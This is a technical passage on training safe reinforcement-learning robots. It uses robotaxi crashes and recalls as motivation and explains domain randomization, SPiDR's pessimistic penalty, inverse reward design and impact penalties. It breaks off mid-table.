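On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) while pulling over. Koopman (2024) pieced together this sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from the reports of investigators Cruise had hired.

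The car had been tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Almost five seconds before it hit the pedestrian itself, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but the system didn't account for one. After the Nissan hit her, the car lost track of her and detected her only intermittently. Some Cruise staff later described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

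Cruise maintained that its car "unavoidably struck her". But Koopman, citing the engineering investigation, writes that the car would have avoided her completely if it had begun braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car did nothing until about a quarter of a second before impact.

The car's response to the impact was arguably a worse failure. According to Cruise, the system misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed by keeping the system from recognizing that the car was already in the outermost lane. The designers intended the manoeuvre to make the car safer after a crash, but they implicitly assumed that nobody was underneath. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before any remote operator could assess the situation. It stopped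 for good only because the trapped pedestrian made a wheel spin, which the system registered as a fault in the car's motion.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The system used machine learning to predict where the pedestrian would go, but Cruise attributed the dragging to the misclassified impact and the mapping error, and did not mention reinforcement learning.

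### Robotaxis in a blackout and a flood

A power failure on 20 December 2025 cut electricity to nearly one-third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had anticipated traffic lights that don't work. The company told Bloomberg Government that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and handled 7,000 of them that day (*Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). But a car at a dark signal sometimes sends Waymo's staff a request to confirm its choice, and Smart Cities Dive reports that these requests overwhelmed the company's ability to respond. Cars froze and caused traffic jams, and Waymo directed the fleet to pull over.

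Waymo had prepared for a dark traffic signal but not for thousands of them at once. The bottleneck was the staff who answered the cars' requests, so a simulator that tested one car at one dark junction would not have shown the problem. The failure therefore had little to do with whether Waymo had used reinforcement learning to train the cars.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected potentially impassable water and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt.

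The car detected the water, so the hazard was present in its observations. The system may have underestimated what deep water does to a moving car, or given that danger too little weight compared with the risk of stopping on a fast road. Waymo left the cause field blank on the NHTSA form and didn't describe how it had trained the system, so the form doesn't show which explanation is right or whether reinforcement learning played a part. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy for the 3,791 affected vehicles, it kept them away from places and weather in which fast roads were likely to flood.

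### Hazards that came back after a fix

In May 2026, another Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the way ahead cleared, the car drove on without a signal from the officer and collided with another vehicle, according to an account of the recall filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo found that the system didn't reliably retain an officer's command while the officer was out of sight. The Uber and Cruise systems also failed to use necessary information that they had already sensed. The Uber system discarded a pedestrian's history whenever it relabelled her, and the Cruise system lost track of a woman it had just recorded being hit.

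Waymo completed an update for hand signals on 6 November, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times. Problems with closed roads were harder to fix. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that the company had already recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo then restricted where its system could drive, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, Tiền Phong reports.

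None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. California still barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's two November recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The press accounts of these recalls describe what the cars did but not how Waymo trained them.

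Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with stopped school buses. The company updated its whole fleet in November 2025 after cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past buses with flashing red lights and extended stop signs. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after it. Waymo's engineers knew about the hazard when they wrote the update, so an omission from their list of hazards can't explain the later incidents.

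## Varying the simulator to cover unknown conditions

Every floor in the warehouse simulator has the grip of dry concrete. The designers know that real floors differ, but not which ones are slippery or how slippery they are. They can therefore train the robot on thousands of simulated floors with varying grip and hope that the real floor resembles some of them. Engineers call this method *domain randomization*, and they use it for anything they can express as a number, such as the weight of a load, the delay in a motor or the noise in a scanner.

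### Training across many simulators

The designers choose which parameters to vary and then set a range for each. In the original form of the method, as *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) describes it, they pick broad ranges that look reasonable and treat every value in a range as equally likely. For the friction coefficient of the floor, they might choose 0.4 to 0.8. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a new value for every parameter. A single policy has to cope with all of them, and training looks for the policy that maximizes

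E[ J(π, ξ) ]

where ξ stands for the drawn values, J for the expected reward in a simulator with those values, and E for the average over all draws. On these floors, a robot braking from two metres per second needs between 25 and 51 centimetres to stop. A policy that brakes half a metre before a crossing will overshoot slightly on the worst of them, so it learns to brake a little earlier.

*GzDRL* (2026) gives a small example in which a simulated four-rotor drone balances a pendulum. Every ten episodes, the simulator multiplied the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times by separate factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The policy trained this way averaged a reward of 398 during training, compared with 428 for a policy trained with fixed values. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied values, the first policy averaged 643 and the second 440.

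Varying the simulator also makes its errors harder to exploit. A warehouse robot can learn to time a tight turn so that it overlaps a rack only between two collision checks. If the timing of the checks changes at random, the policy incurs the penalty on 60% of those turns, so training favors leaving more room.

Setting the ranges is the difficult part. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range that includes the true value can be of little use if training almost never draws a value near it. Ranges that are too wide make the policy overcautious. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot missed its commanded forward speed by 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with ranges tuned for that robot. Jakobi and colleagues had found the same pattern with the Khepera, where noise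 helped at the measured level but not at double that level.

Two refinements remove some of the guesswork in choosing the ranges. *Automatic domain randomization* widens each range once the policy performs well enough within the current one. *Offline domain randomization* fits the distribution to a fixed set of recordings from the real system before training starts, so that most sampled values are plausible.

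### Transfer to physical robots

The best evidence for domain randomization is that policies trained only in simulation often work on physical robots without further training, which engineers call *zero-shot transfer*. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested this with robot arms by varying the background, lighting, clutter on the table, table height and camera position. Policies trained without variation had low success rates on the real robot. Varying the table height and camera position helped most, and varying all five factors gave the highest success rate.

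Simulators leave out features of the physical robot, such as worn joints and dragging cables, so a policy that works on the real robot must tolerate some omissions. But most tests on physical robots measure whether the robot completes its task, and they seldom include enough trials to detect a rare accident. By the rule of three, thirty trials without an accident only support the claim that accidents happen in fewer than about one trial in ten.

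### How an average can hide the real cost

Designers usually apply a safety limit to the average over all the simulated versions. Suppose the floors are slippery in one simulated warehouse in ten. The policy causes 0.4 collisions per trip there and none in the other nine, so the average is 0.04, which meets a limit of 0.05. But the company has only one warehouse, and if its floors are slippery, its robots will collide at eight times the permitted rate.

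The average can also be too low because every version contains the same error. *SPiDR* (Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, each of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost from then on. In the simulators, action A leads there with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.5. In reality, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The cost limit corresponds to a probability of 0.6. Training picks action A, which earns more reward and meets the limit exactly in simulation, but in reality its cost is 17% over the limit. Action B would have met the limit in reality. All the simulated versions have the same probabilities, so drawing more of them wouldn't help.

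### SPiDR's bound and penalty

SPiDR is short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". It starts from a bound on the real cost of a policy:

C_real(π) ≤ E[ C_ξ(π) ] + γL/(1 − γ) · E[ D(s, a) ]

The first term on the right is the average simulated cost. D(s, a) is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state after action a in state s. The second average is over the simulated versions and the situations the policy encounters in them. L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state.

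An error in the dynamics puts the robot in a slightly wrong state, which changes its future cost by at most L times the size of the error. Such errors can occur at every step, and adding them up with discounting gives the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. If the simulator misplaces the robot by a millimetre per step and L is 2 per metre, the real cost can exceed the simulated one by up to about 0.2. A designer who wants a real cost of at most 1 must keep the simulated cost below 0.8.

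The bound is tight only if the cost changes gradually. A robot that stops a centimetre short of a worker incurs no cost, but one that stops a centimetre further on incurs the full cost of a collision. L then has to be very large, and the bound may be too loose to use.

There is a more basic problem, which is that nobody can compute D or L without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces the whole second term with an estimate from simulation. It gives the same state and act to n simulated versions and measures how much their predictions differ:

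v(s, a) = Var(s′₁) + Var(s′₂) + …

Here s′₁, s′₂ and so on are the components of the next state, such as position and speed, and each variance is taken across the n predictions. The cost used in training becomes

c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a)

where λ sets how heavily training penalizes disagreement.

In the warehouse example, three simulated floors have friction coefficients of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If a robot moving at two metres per second brakes as hard as it can, the three versions predict speeds of 1.61, 1.41 and 1.22 metres per second after a tenth of a second, with a variance of about 0.026. If λ is 40, that tenth of a second adds about 1 to the cost. If the robot instead slows gently, by one metre per second each second, all three floors have enough grip, so the predictions agree and nothing is added. Training therefore favours a policy that begins to brake two metres before the crossing.

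The algorithm changes little in an ordinary training run:

1. Draw many simulated versions and let the policy act in all of them in parallel.
2. At each step, give the current state and act to n further versions and record the next state that each one predicts.
3. Compute v(s, a) from those predictions and add λ · v(s, a) to the cost.
4. Train the policy on the rewards and the increased costs, under the original limit, with any algorithm for constrained problems.

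In the three tasks where the researchers varied n, eight versions in the second step were enough to keep the cost within the limit. Even 32 slowed training only slightly.

### SPiDR on two robots and in simulation

The researchers tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so harder impacts counted for more. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and it incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint entered the outermost 25% of its range, where the legs can strike each other. The researchers trained every policy in simulation, then ran each one five times on the real car or ten times on the real Go1.

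SPiDR's policies kept the average cost within the limit on both robots. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to the real robot, so how well the robot followed commands gave little indication of which method was safer. On the car, SPiDR also did better at the task, because the other policy often drove too fast and overshot the target.

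A rival method called RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. However, RAMU trains in a single simulator, and the team didn't try combining it with domain randomization. On the car, the team also tried the simpler precaution of training under a stricter cost limit. Even with a limit of zero in simulation, the cost on the real car was too high, partly because the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that met that limit.

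These results are good, but the way λ was chosen weakens the claim of zero-shot safety. The researchers first estimated the size of v in simulation and chose candidate values of λ that made the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then started with the largest value on the real robot and lowered it until the measured cost came close to the limit. They tested values from 45 to 65 on the car, and at 45 it met the limit and still reached the target. According to As and colleagues, if the first value is large enough, the first run is safe and later runs only improve performance. The designer must therefore judge how large that value needs to be before any real run.

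The researchers also ran six tasks entirely in simulation, with one set of simulators for training and a different one for testing. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six, while ordinary domain randomization met it in none. In a task with a running four-legged robot, the training simulators all had the same floor friction, and the test lowered the friction coefficient by up to 0.95. In the simulated car task, training used a simple model of steering without tyre forces, and the test used one with tyre forces and a detailed motor. Of the four methods tested, only SPiDR stayed within the cost limit in the car task.

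### Inferring the real conditions

A policy trained on many floors has to compromise between them unless it can work out which floor it is on. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, prove a lower bound on the loss from this compromise. Suppose two environments look the same in some state but require different actions, and the right action in each is better than the wrong one by at least δ. Any policy that can't tell the environments apart then loses at least δ/2 in one of them, however much it trains.

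Their method lets the policy tell them apart. During training, a second network, the *encoder*, learns to summarize a set of recorded steps as a few numbers, z, that capture how the current environment behaves. The policy receives z along with its observations. After deployment, the encoder estimates z from a little real data and refines the estimate as more arrives. If ε(N) is the expected error of the estimate after N recorded steps, the cost of the deployed policy is at most

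d + L · ε(N)

where d is the limit used in training and L is how fast the cost can change with z. With a limit of 10, an error of 0.5 and L = 2, the cost may reach 11. As N grows, the error shrinks towards zero and the cost returns to the limit.

The policy starts out cautious because its estimate of z is still poor. The algorithm predicts a distribution of future costs for each action, rather than only the average, and at first it scores actions mainly by the worst part of that distribution. It includes more of the better outcomes as the estimate of z improves.

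The tests compared five methods on a Safety Gym navigation task and on a driving task in which a vehicle smooths out stop-and-go traffic. "Deployment" here meant running in new simulated environments, not on physical machines.

| Method | Navigation: cost (limit 10) | Navigation: reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) | Driving: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One simulator | 29.62 | 91.43 | 30.98 | 284.44 |
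| Domain randomization | 35.92 | 83.17 | 21.58 | 405.28 |
| Adversarial observations | 24.07 | 12.90 | 27.80 | 365.99 |
| SPiDR | 11.20 | 43.44 | 18.53 | 279.88 |
| Encoder with caution | 8.86 | 49.59 | 16.80 | 364.85 |

All five had satisfied the navigation limit in training. SPiDR exceeded it slightly in deployment, although its developers had found it safe on a version of the same task. Han and Feng ran this comparison themselves, and they note that SPiDR can become overly conservative with the wide training ranges that suit their method. In some runs, the SPiDR agent avoided costs by stopping completely. The driving rewards varied so much between runs that the differences in that column mean little.

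The bound assumes that the real environment stays the same and lies within the range of the training environments. Han and Feng leave sudden changes, such as a shift from dry to icy pavement, for future work, and oil on the warehouse floor is the same kind of problem. If one in a hundred approaches to a crossing is oily, there is a 37% chance that the robot's first hundred approaches are all dry. The encoder would then estimate with increasing certainty that this warehouse has good floors, and the policy would have become less cautious by the time the robot reached the oil.

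### Searching for dangerous scenarios

Random draws seldom produce the combination of conditions that leads to an accident, so engineers also search for it deliberately. *Falsification* is a search for a scenario in which a system breaks a stated safety requirement. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues, 2022) applied it to an emergency braking system in the CARLA driving simulator. A pedestrian crosses the road in front of the car, and the search can change the starting positions of the car and the pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed and acceleration, and the weather. The values listed for these five variables give 100,000 combinations.

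A reinforcement-learning program chooses one combination, and the simulator runs it. The program is rewarded for danger, with a reward that increases with the number of steps the car spends closer to the pedestrian than a calculated safe distance, and with how close the two are at the end. This lets the program learn from near misses which direction to search in, which a random search can't do. Testers can use the program without knowing how the braking system works.

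Karunakaran and colleagues acknowledge that falsification doesn't produce a statistical argument for safety. A collision shows that the system has a fault, but a search that finds none may have stopped too early. Neither result shows how often the scenario occurs on real roads. A scenario that makes one braking system fail may be harmless with another, so engineers have to repeat the search when they change the policy.

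Designers can also train the policy against an adversary that tries to make it fail. This protects the policy only against things the adversary can change. In Han and Feng's tests, the adversary altered the agent's observations during training, but the dynamics changed in deployment, and the policy exceeded both cost limits by a wide margin. Similarly, an adversary that controls only pedestrians and the weather cannot expose the policy to a forklift raising its forks into the robot's path.

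### Learned world models

Programmers have to write the physics of an ordinary simulator, whereas a *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens next. Agents have already learned a simple driving benchmark entirely inside such a model. If the recordings include spills, a world model could learn how robots slide on them without anyone programming the physics of liquids, which would remove one reason hazards are missing from simulators.

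Recordings contain few rare events. In 2022, Karunakaran and colleagues described sampling unusual cases from learned generative models as an unsolved problem, because such cases have a low probability in the model too. If a model lets developers specify a scene, they can request a rare one directly, but the scene can look right and still have the wrong consequences. A flooded road is easy to depict, and the Waymo car in San Antonio did detect the water. To train a policy for that road, a model would have to predict when the current moves the car, and few recordings show a car in that situation. To check the prediction, engineers would need the kind of real recordings that they built the model to replace.

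Learned models have one advantage over randomized ones. When several networks are trained on the same recordings, their predictions often differ in situations that the recordings barely cover, including some that no designer thought of. Penalizing a policy where the predictions differ could therefore steer it away from unfamiliar situations. This penalty wouldn't help with the raised forks, which the robot's scanner can't detect.

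### When every version omits the hazard

SPiDR's penalty depends on disagreement between simulated versions. If the designers vary the load and the motor delay but give every floor the same grip, grip causes no disagreement and adds nothing to the penalty. The forks in the aisle also add nothing if no version contains them. Making λ larger has no effect for either hazard, since it multiplies zero.

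The theory behind SPiDR excludes such cases by assumption. The safety proof uses the true mismatch D, and a separate theorem connects D to v:

largest D(s, a) ≤ C₁ · v(s, a) + C₂ · ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The last two terms shrink as n grows, but the term with ε doesn't. It stands for how far the real dynamics may lie from the average of the simulated ones, and v doesn't measure it. As and colleagues assume that this distance, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is small. The divergence is infinite if something can happen in reality that has zero probability in every simulator, so the theorem doesn't cover a slide that no simulated version can produce. They also assume that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount. Without this assumption, they write, the variance "trivially underestimates any model mismatch".

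The proof of this theorem also assumes a finite number of states, whereas a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Theory for ordinary domain randomization has a similar limitation. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds on its sim-to-real gap all require at least a finite set of actions, but most robots have continuous controls.

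Another shared assumption is that the simulator and the world have the same states. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, show that designers can relax it in one useful case. They train a policy for a four-rotor drone in a simplified simulator that contains only position and velocity. The policy commands a tilt, and the simulated drone has that tilt at once. A real drone takes time to tilt, and a separate controller keeps it as close as possible to the command. The probability that the real drone stays in its safe region throughout the run is at least

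1 − δ − L(e₀ + βG)/(1 − α)

Here δ is the permitted chance of leaving the safe region in the simplified simulator, e₀ is the initial error in the tilt, and G is how much the commands change over the run. β is the error that each change adds, and α is the share of the error that remains after one step; both depend on the controller. L is how strongly an error in the tilt affects the drone's movement. With δ = 0.05, L = 0.1, α = 0.5 and e₀ + βG = 0.1, the guaranteed chance of staying in the safe region falls from 95% to 93%.

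So a simulator can omit part of the state without losing the guarantee, provided the designers know what they omitted and have a controller for it. They have no such controller for a forklift they don't know about. The safe region is also the same in the simulator and the world, and depends only on the states the simulator includes.

### Policies that cope outside their ranges

Defenders of domain randomization reasonably reply that a policy that has to work under thousands of different conditions can't rely on any one of them, so it may learn habits that also work under conditions nobody simulated. For example, the warehouse robot trained on simulated floors with friction coefficients between 0.4 and 0.8, but SPiDR's penalty led it to brake at only 1 m/s², which requires a coefficient of just 0.10. The film of oil has a coefficient of 0.15, so the robot stops in time on a floor far more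 slippery than any it trained on, without its designers having to anticipate oil.

Some experiments support this. In the SPiDR tests, policies stayed within their limits when friction, mass or tyre forces changed in ways that training had not included. Han and Feng trained their driving policy with brakes at 50% to 100% of normal strength and tested it at 20% to 50%, along with other changes. Its average cost remained below the limit, although their theorem doesn't cover conditions so far outside the training range. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies* reports that wider training ranges generally make a walking robot more robust outside them.

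But in the same experiments, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization alone exceeded the cost limit on both of SPiDR's physical robots, in all six of its simulated tasks and in both of Han and Feng's. In the navigation task, the average cost was higher than that of a policy trained in one simulator. When As and colleagues widened the range of the race car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policy still exceeded its limit in the simulated test. A second survey titled *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that neither narrow nor wide ranges cover contact effects that the simulator doesn't model, so engineers must test transfer on the real system.

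Caution seems to help, with variation guiding where it should apply. The robot copes with oil because the designers varied grip, and oil is an extreme case of low grip. If they had varied only the lighting and the load, the robot would have had no reason to brake gently. Designers therefore don't have to foresee each hazard, but they must vary something that the hazard also affects.

### A shared list of costs

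All these tests changed how the machine moves. None added a kind of harm that the training costs had left out, and the theory doesn't allow for one. SPiDR's formal model, like the one Tangri and Calliess use, gives the simulated and real environments the same cost function. If that function doesn't count blocking the fire exit as a harm, a robot that blocks it all day has a real cost of zero.

Han and Feng's model is more general because costs can differ between environments. Their encoder receives the cost of each recorded step, so in principle it could learn that parking by the fire exit carries a penalty in some warehouses. That would require training environments with such a penalty and a detector in the real warehouse that reports when it happens. Designers who had both would already know that parking there is a hazard.

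SPiDR's penalty could even make the problem worse by favoring policies that leave the robot parked in front of the exit. A parked robot stays where it is on any floor, with any load and any motor delay, so all the simulated versions predict the same result and the penalty for disagreement is zero. Driving to another waiting place would usually incur some penalty.

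## Penalties that do not name the hazard

Varying a simulator adds no new penalties, but researchers have proposed two ways to discourage harms that no designer listed. In *inverse reward design*, the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what its designers want and acts cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover. An *impact penalty* lowers the agent's reward when it makes any change to the world or loses any options in it.

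### The written reward as evidence

Suppose the designers wrote the warehouse robot's reward with only bare concrete floors in mind. On its first day, the robot detects a strip of wet paint. The reward has no term for paint, so an ordinary agent assigns it a value of zero and drives through it if that saves a step. A new employee with the same instructions would more likely assume that the designers hadn't thought of paint.

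*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents an agent that makes a similar inference. The paper assumes that designers tend to write a proxy reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment, so the proxy is evidence of what they want there but not elsewhere.

In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps taken and the number of grass squares crossed. Let w be the weights the designers truly want, v the weights they wrote down, and f(v) the average feature counts of an agent that follows v in training. The probability that the designers write v is

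P(v | w) = exp( β · w·f(v) ) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy they might have written, and β measures how good they are at writing rewards. If they choose between two proxies whose behaviour is truly worth 10 and 8, they pick the better one 88% of the time at β = 1, but only 55% of the time at β = 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives the agent's belief about the true weights:

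P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · P(v | w)

Training included no paint, so the paint count in f(v) is zero for every proxy. The true weight on paint is therefore always multiplied by zero and has no effect on P(v | w). The agent remains as unsure about paint as it was before it read the reward, although it may have learned a good deal about collisions from the same calculation.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the agent careful. Suppose it considers −100, 0 and +100 equally likely as the value of crossing the paint, and crossing saves 6 steps that each carry a penalty of 1. Crossing gains 6 on average, so an agent that maximizes the average crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the agent sample possible weights and choose the route with the best worst case. In the worst case, crossing is 94 worse than going round, so the agent goes round.

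A worst case also needs a reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to one another. If the agent compares every route with staying where it is, it tends to stay put when it is very unsure. In a preliminary comparison, the average feature counts from training worked best as the reference, which makes the agent fall back on routes like those it took in training.

### Lavaland

The test world, Lavaland, is a grid with four types of terrain: dirt, grass, lava and the target. The robot should reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, so the designer's proxy reward only weighed route length against grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared their agent with one that optimized the proxy as written.

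The experiment had four versions. In the first, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including one for lava that was always zero in training. In the second, it had two sensors whose readings always matched in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target.

The other two versions had no lava indicator. Each square produced 50 numbers, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In the third version, she fitted a linear formula that predicted these rewards directly from the 50 numbers, using 1,000 sampled examples of the known terrains. In the fourth, she trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and assigned a reward to each label.

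The cautious agent avoided lava in the first version and was misled by the conflicting sensors less often than the literal agent in the second. The third version gave essentially the same result, even though nothing in the robot's software represented lava. Lava produced unfamiliar numbers, and rewards that penalized those numbers were as likely as the one the designer wrote. The paper shows the rates of entering lava in a bar chart, without exact percentages.

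The fourth version was much harder for both agents. The classifier had to give every lava square one of three familiar labels, sometimes "target", so the agent had no sign that anything was new. The Uber test vehicle in Tempe had a similar fault, since it never labelled the pedestrian as a pedestrian. A robot that plans from labels would therefore need a way to detect when none of them fits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits of their method. The cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The inference requires the program to solve planning problems explicitly, which becomes a bottleneck in larger worlds. It also works only if the true reward is close to one of the weighted sums under consideration. If the robot received terrain as red, green and blue values, there would probably be no such sum.

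### Behaviour that training seems to approve

In the warehouse, inverse reward design could help with oil if a sensor registered it as something new, but not with the raised forks, which produce the same readings as an empty aisle.

The method could make matters worse in the fire exit example, because the robot already parked there during training. The method assumes that the proxy leads to good behaviour in training, so it counts this parking as evidence that the designers approve. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, criticise the method more generally for not preventing side effects when the reward is already wrong for the training environment.

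Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object to the idea of a single true reward. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer confuses which switch leads to which state. If rewards attach only to pressing switches, any reward that leads to the safe state in her mental picture makes the real agent press the unsafe switch. If she could reward the safe end state itself, one reward would work both in her mental picture and in reality.

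They also compared their method with a simplified version of inverse reward design on 20 sets of small grid problems. The simplified version violated between 0.9 and 6 of the designer's expectations per problem, on average. Their method violated none, but it asked the designer up to 14 questions per problem, on average. The simplified version skipped the inference about possible rewards, so the comparison is weak evidence of how full inverse reward design would perform.

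### Asking the designer

An agent that is unsure what its designer wants can also ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Its designer would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best ticket in training, a $7 nonstop daytime flight, but doesn't notice that she has left overnight flights out of the reward. The program then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would make it buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best ticket, but her choice reveals what she thinks of flying overnight.

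The tests used lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects. A program simulated the designer's answers. When each question compared a small, randomly chosen set of rewards, as few as five questions were enough for the agent to do better in new environments than it did with the original method. But Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training. The questions would help with overnight flights, which were on the training list, but not with lava.

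*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) moves the questions to after deployment. The agent collects the environments it encounters into batches, asks about each batch and updates its belief. In an experiment on 12-by-12 grids, each new batch contained features absent from earlier ones. The agent needed about 40 simulated answers to reach the best possible performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start.

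Because the questions come after the encounter, only caution protects the agent the first time it meets a hazard. While the agent was still unsure, it kept to very safe routes and earned much less reward, and in some cases it stayed near its starting square. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and warns of a worse case, in which an agent prefers a harmful act because it is certain of the reward.

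### A penalty for closing off options

Impact penalties don't require any inference about the designers. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

r − λ · d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, d measures how much they differ, and λ scales the penalty.

The simplest choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But once the agent has broken one vase, it can't get back at all, so breaking a hundred more adds nothing. *Relative reachability* instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the average of γᴺ under the best policy for getting from x to y, where N is the number of steps needed. With γ = 1, this is simply the chance of ever getting there. The measure is then

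d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

Suppose a robot moves around a ring of ten squares, and its destination is four steps away in one direction and six in the other. A vase stands on the shorter route and breaks if the robot drives through it. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and the designers have not considered vases. There are 19 possible states, nine with the vase intact and the robot on one of the other squares, and ten with the vase broken. The robot can reach all 19 while the vase is intact, but only ten after it breaks.

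With γ = 1, breaking the vase therefore gives d = 9/19, or about 0.47. Ordinary driving gives zero, because the robot can always drive back. If λ is 5 and the penalty applies once, the short route is worth −4 − 2.4 = −6.4 and the long one −6. The robot therefore takes the long route, and it would do the same to avoid breaking a lamp or a crate of eggs.

Suppose the robot's job is now to cut the straps on a pallet so that staff can unload it. Cutting the straps is irreversible and puts half of all states out of reach, so the penalty is 2.5. The robot cuts the straps if the reward is 3 but not if it is 2. With a reward of 2, the designers could make cutting worthwhile by lowering λ below 4, but the robot would then stop going round the vase, which it does only if λ is above 4.2.

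Designers could raise the reward for cutting instead. Krakovna and colleagues rely on this in their example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette, where a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. But designers then have to set a high enough reward for every job with an irreversible step. They no longer need a list of everything the robot mustn't break, but they need to know which permanent changes its work requires.

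### Compared with what?

The baseline matters as much as the measure. Using the starting state, an obvious choice, penalizes the agent for changes that would happen without it. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for any departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

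The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt where it would otherwise break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty.

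*Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent then incurs the penalty for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it. To count delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the program also has to simulate what follows from acting and from doing nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in the restaurant, in the vase world and in a world from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments published by DeepMind researchers in 2017. In the Gridworlds environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can never move it out, while a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the unsafe one. The table shows relative reachability with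 γ = 0.99, where "high" means a score at or near 1.

| Penalty | Box | Sushi | Vase on the belt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Relative reachability, starting state | high | 0 | high |
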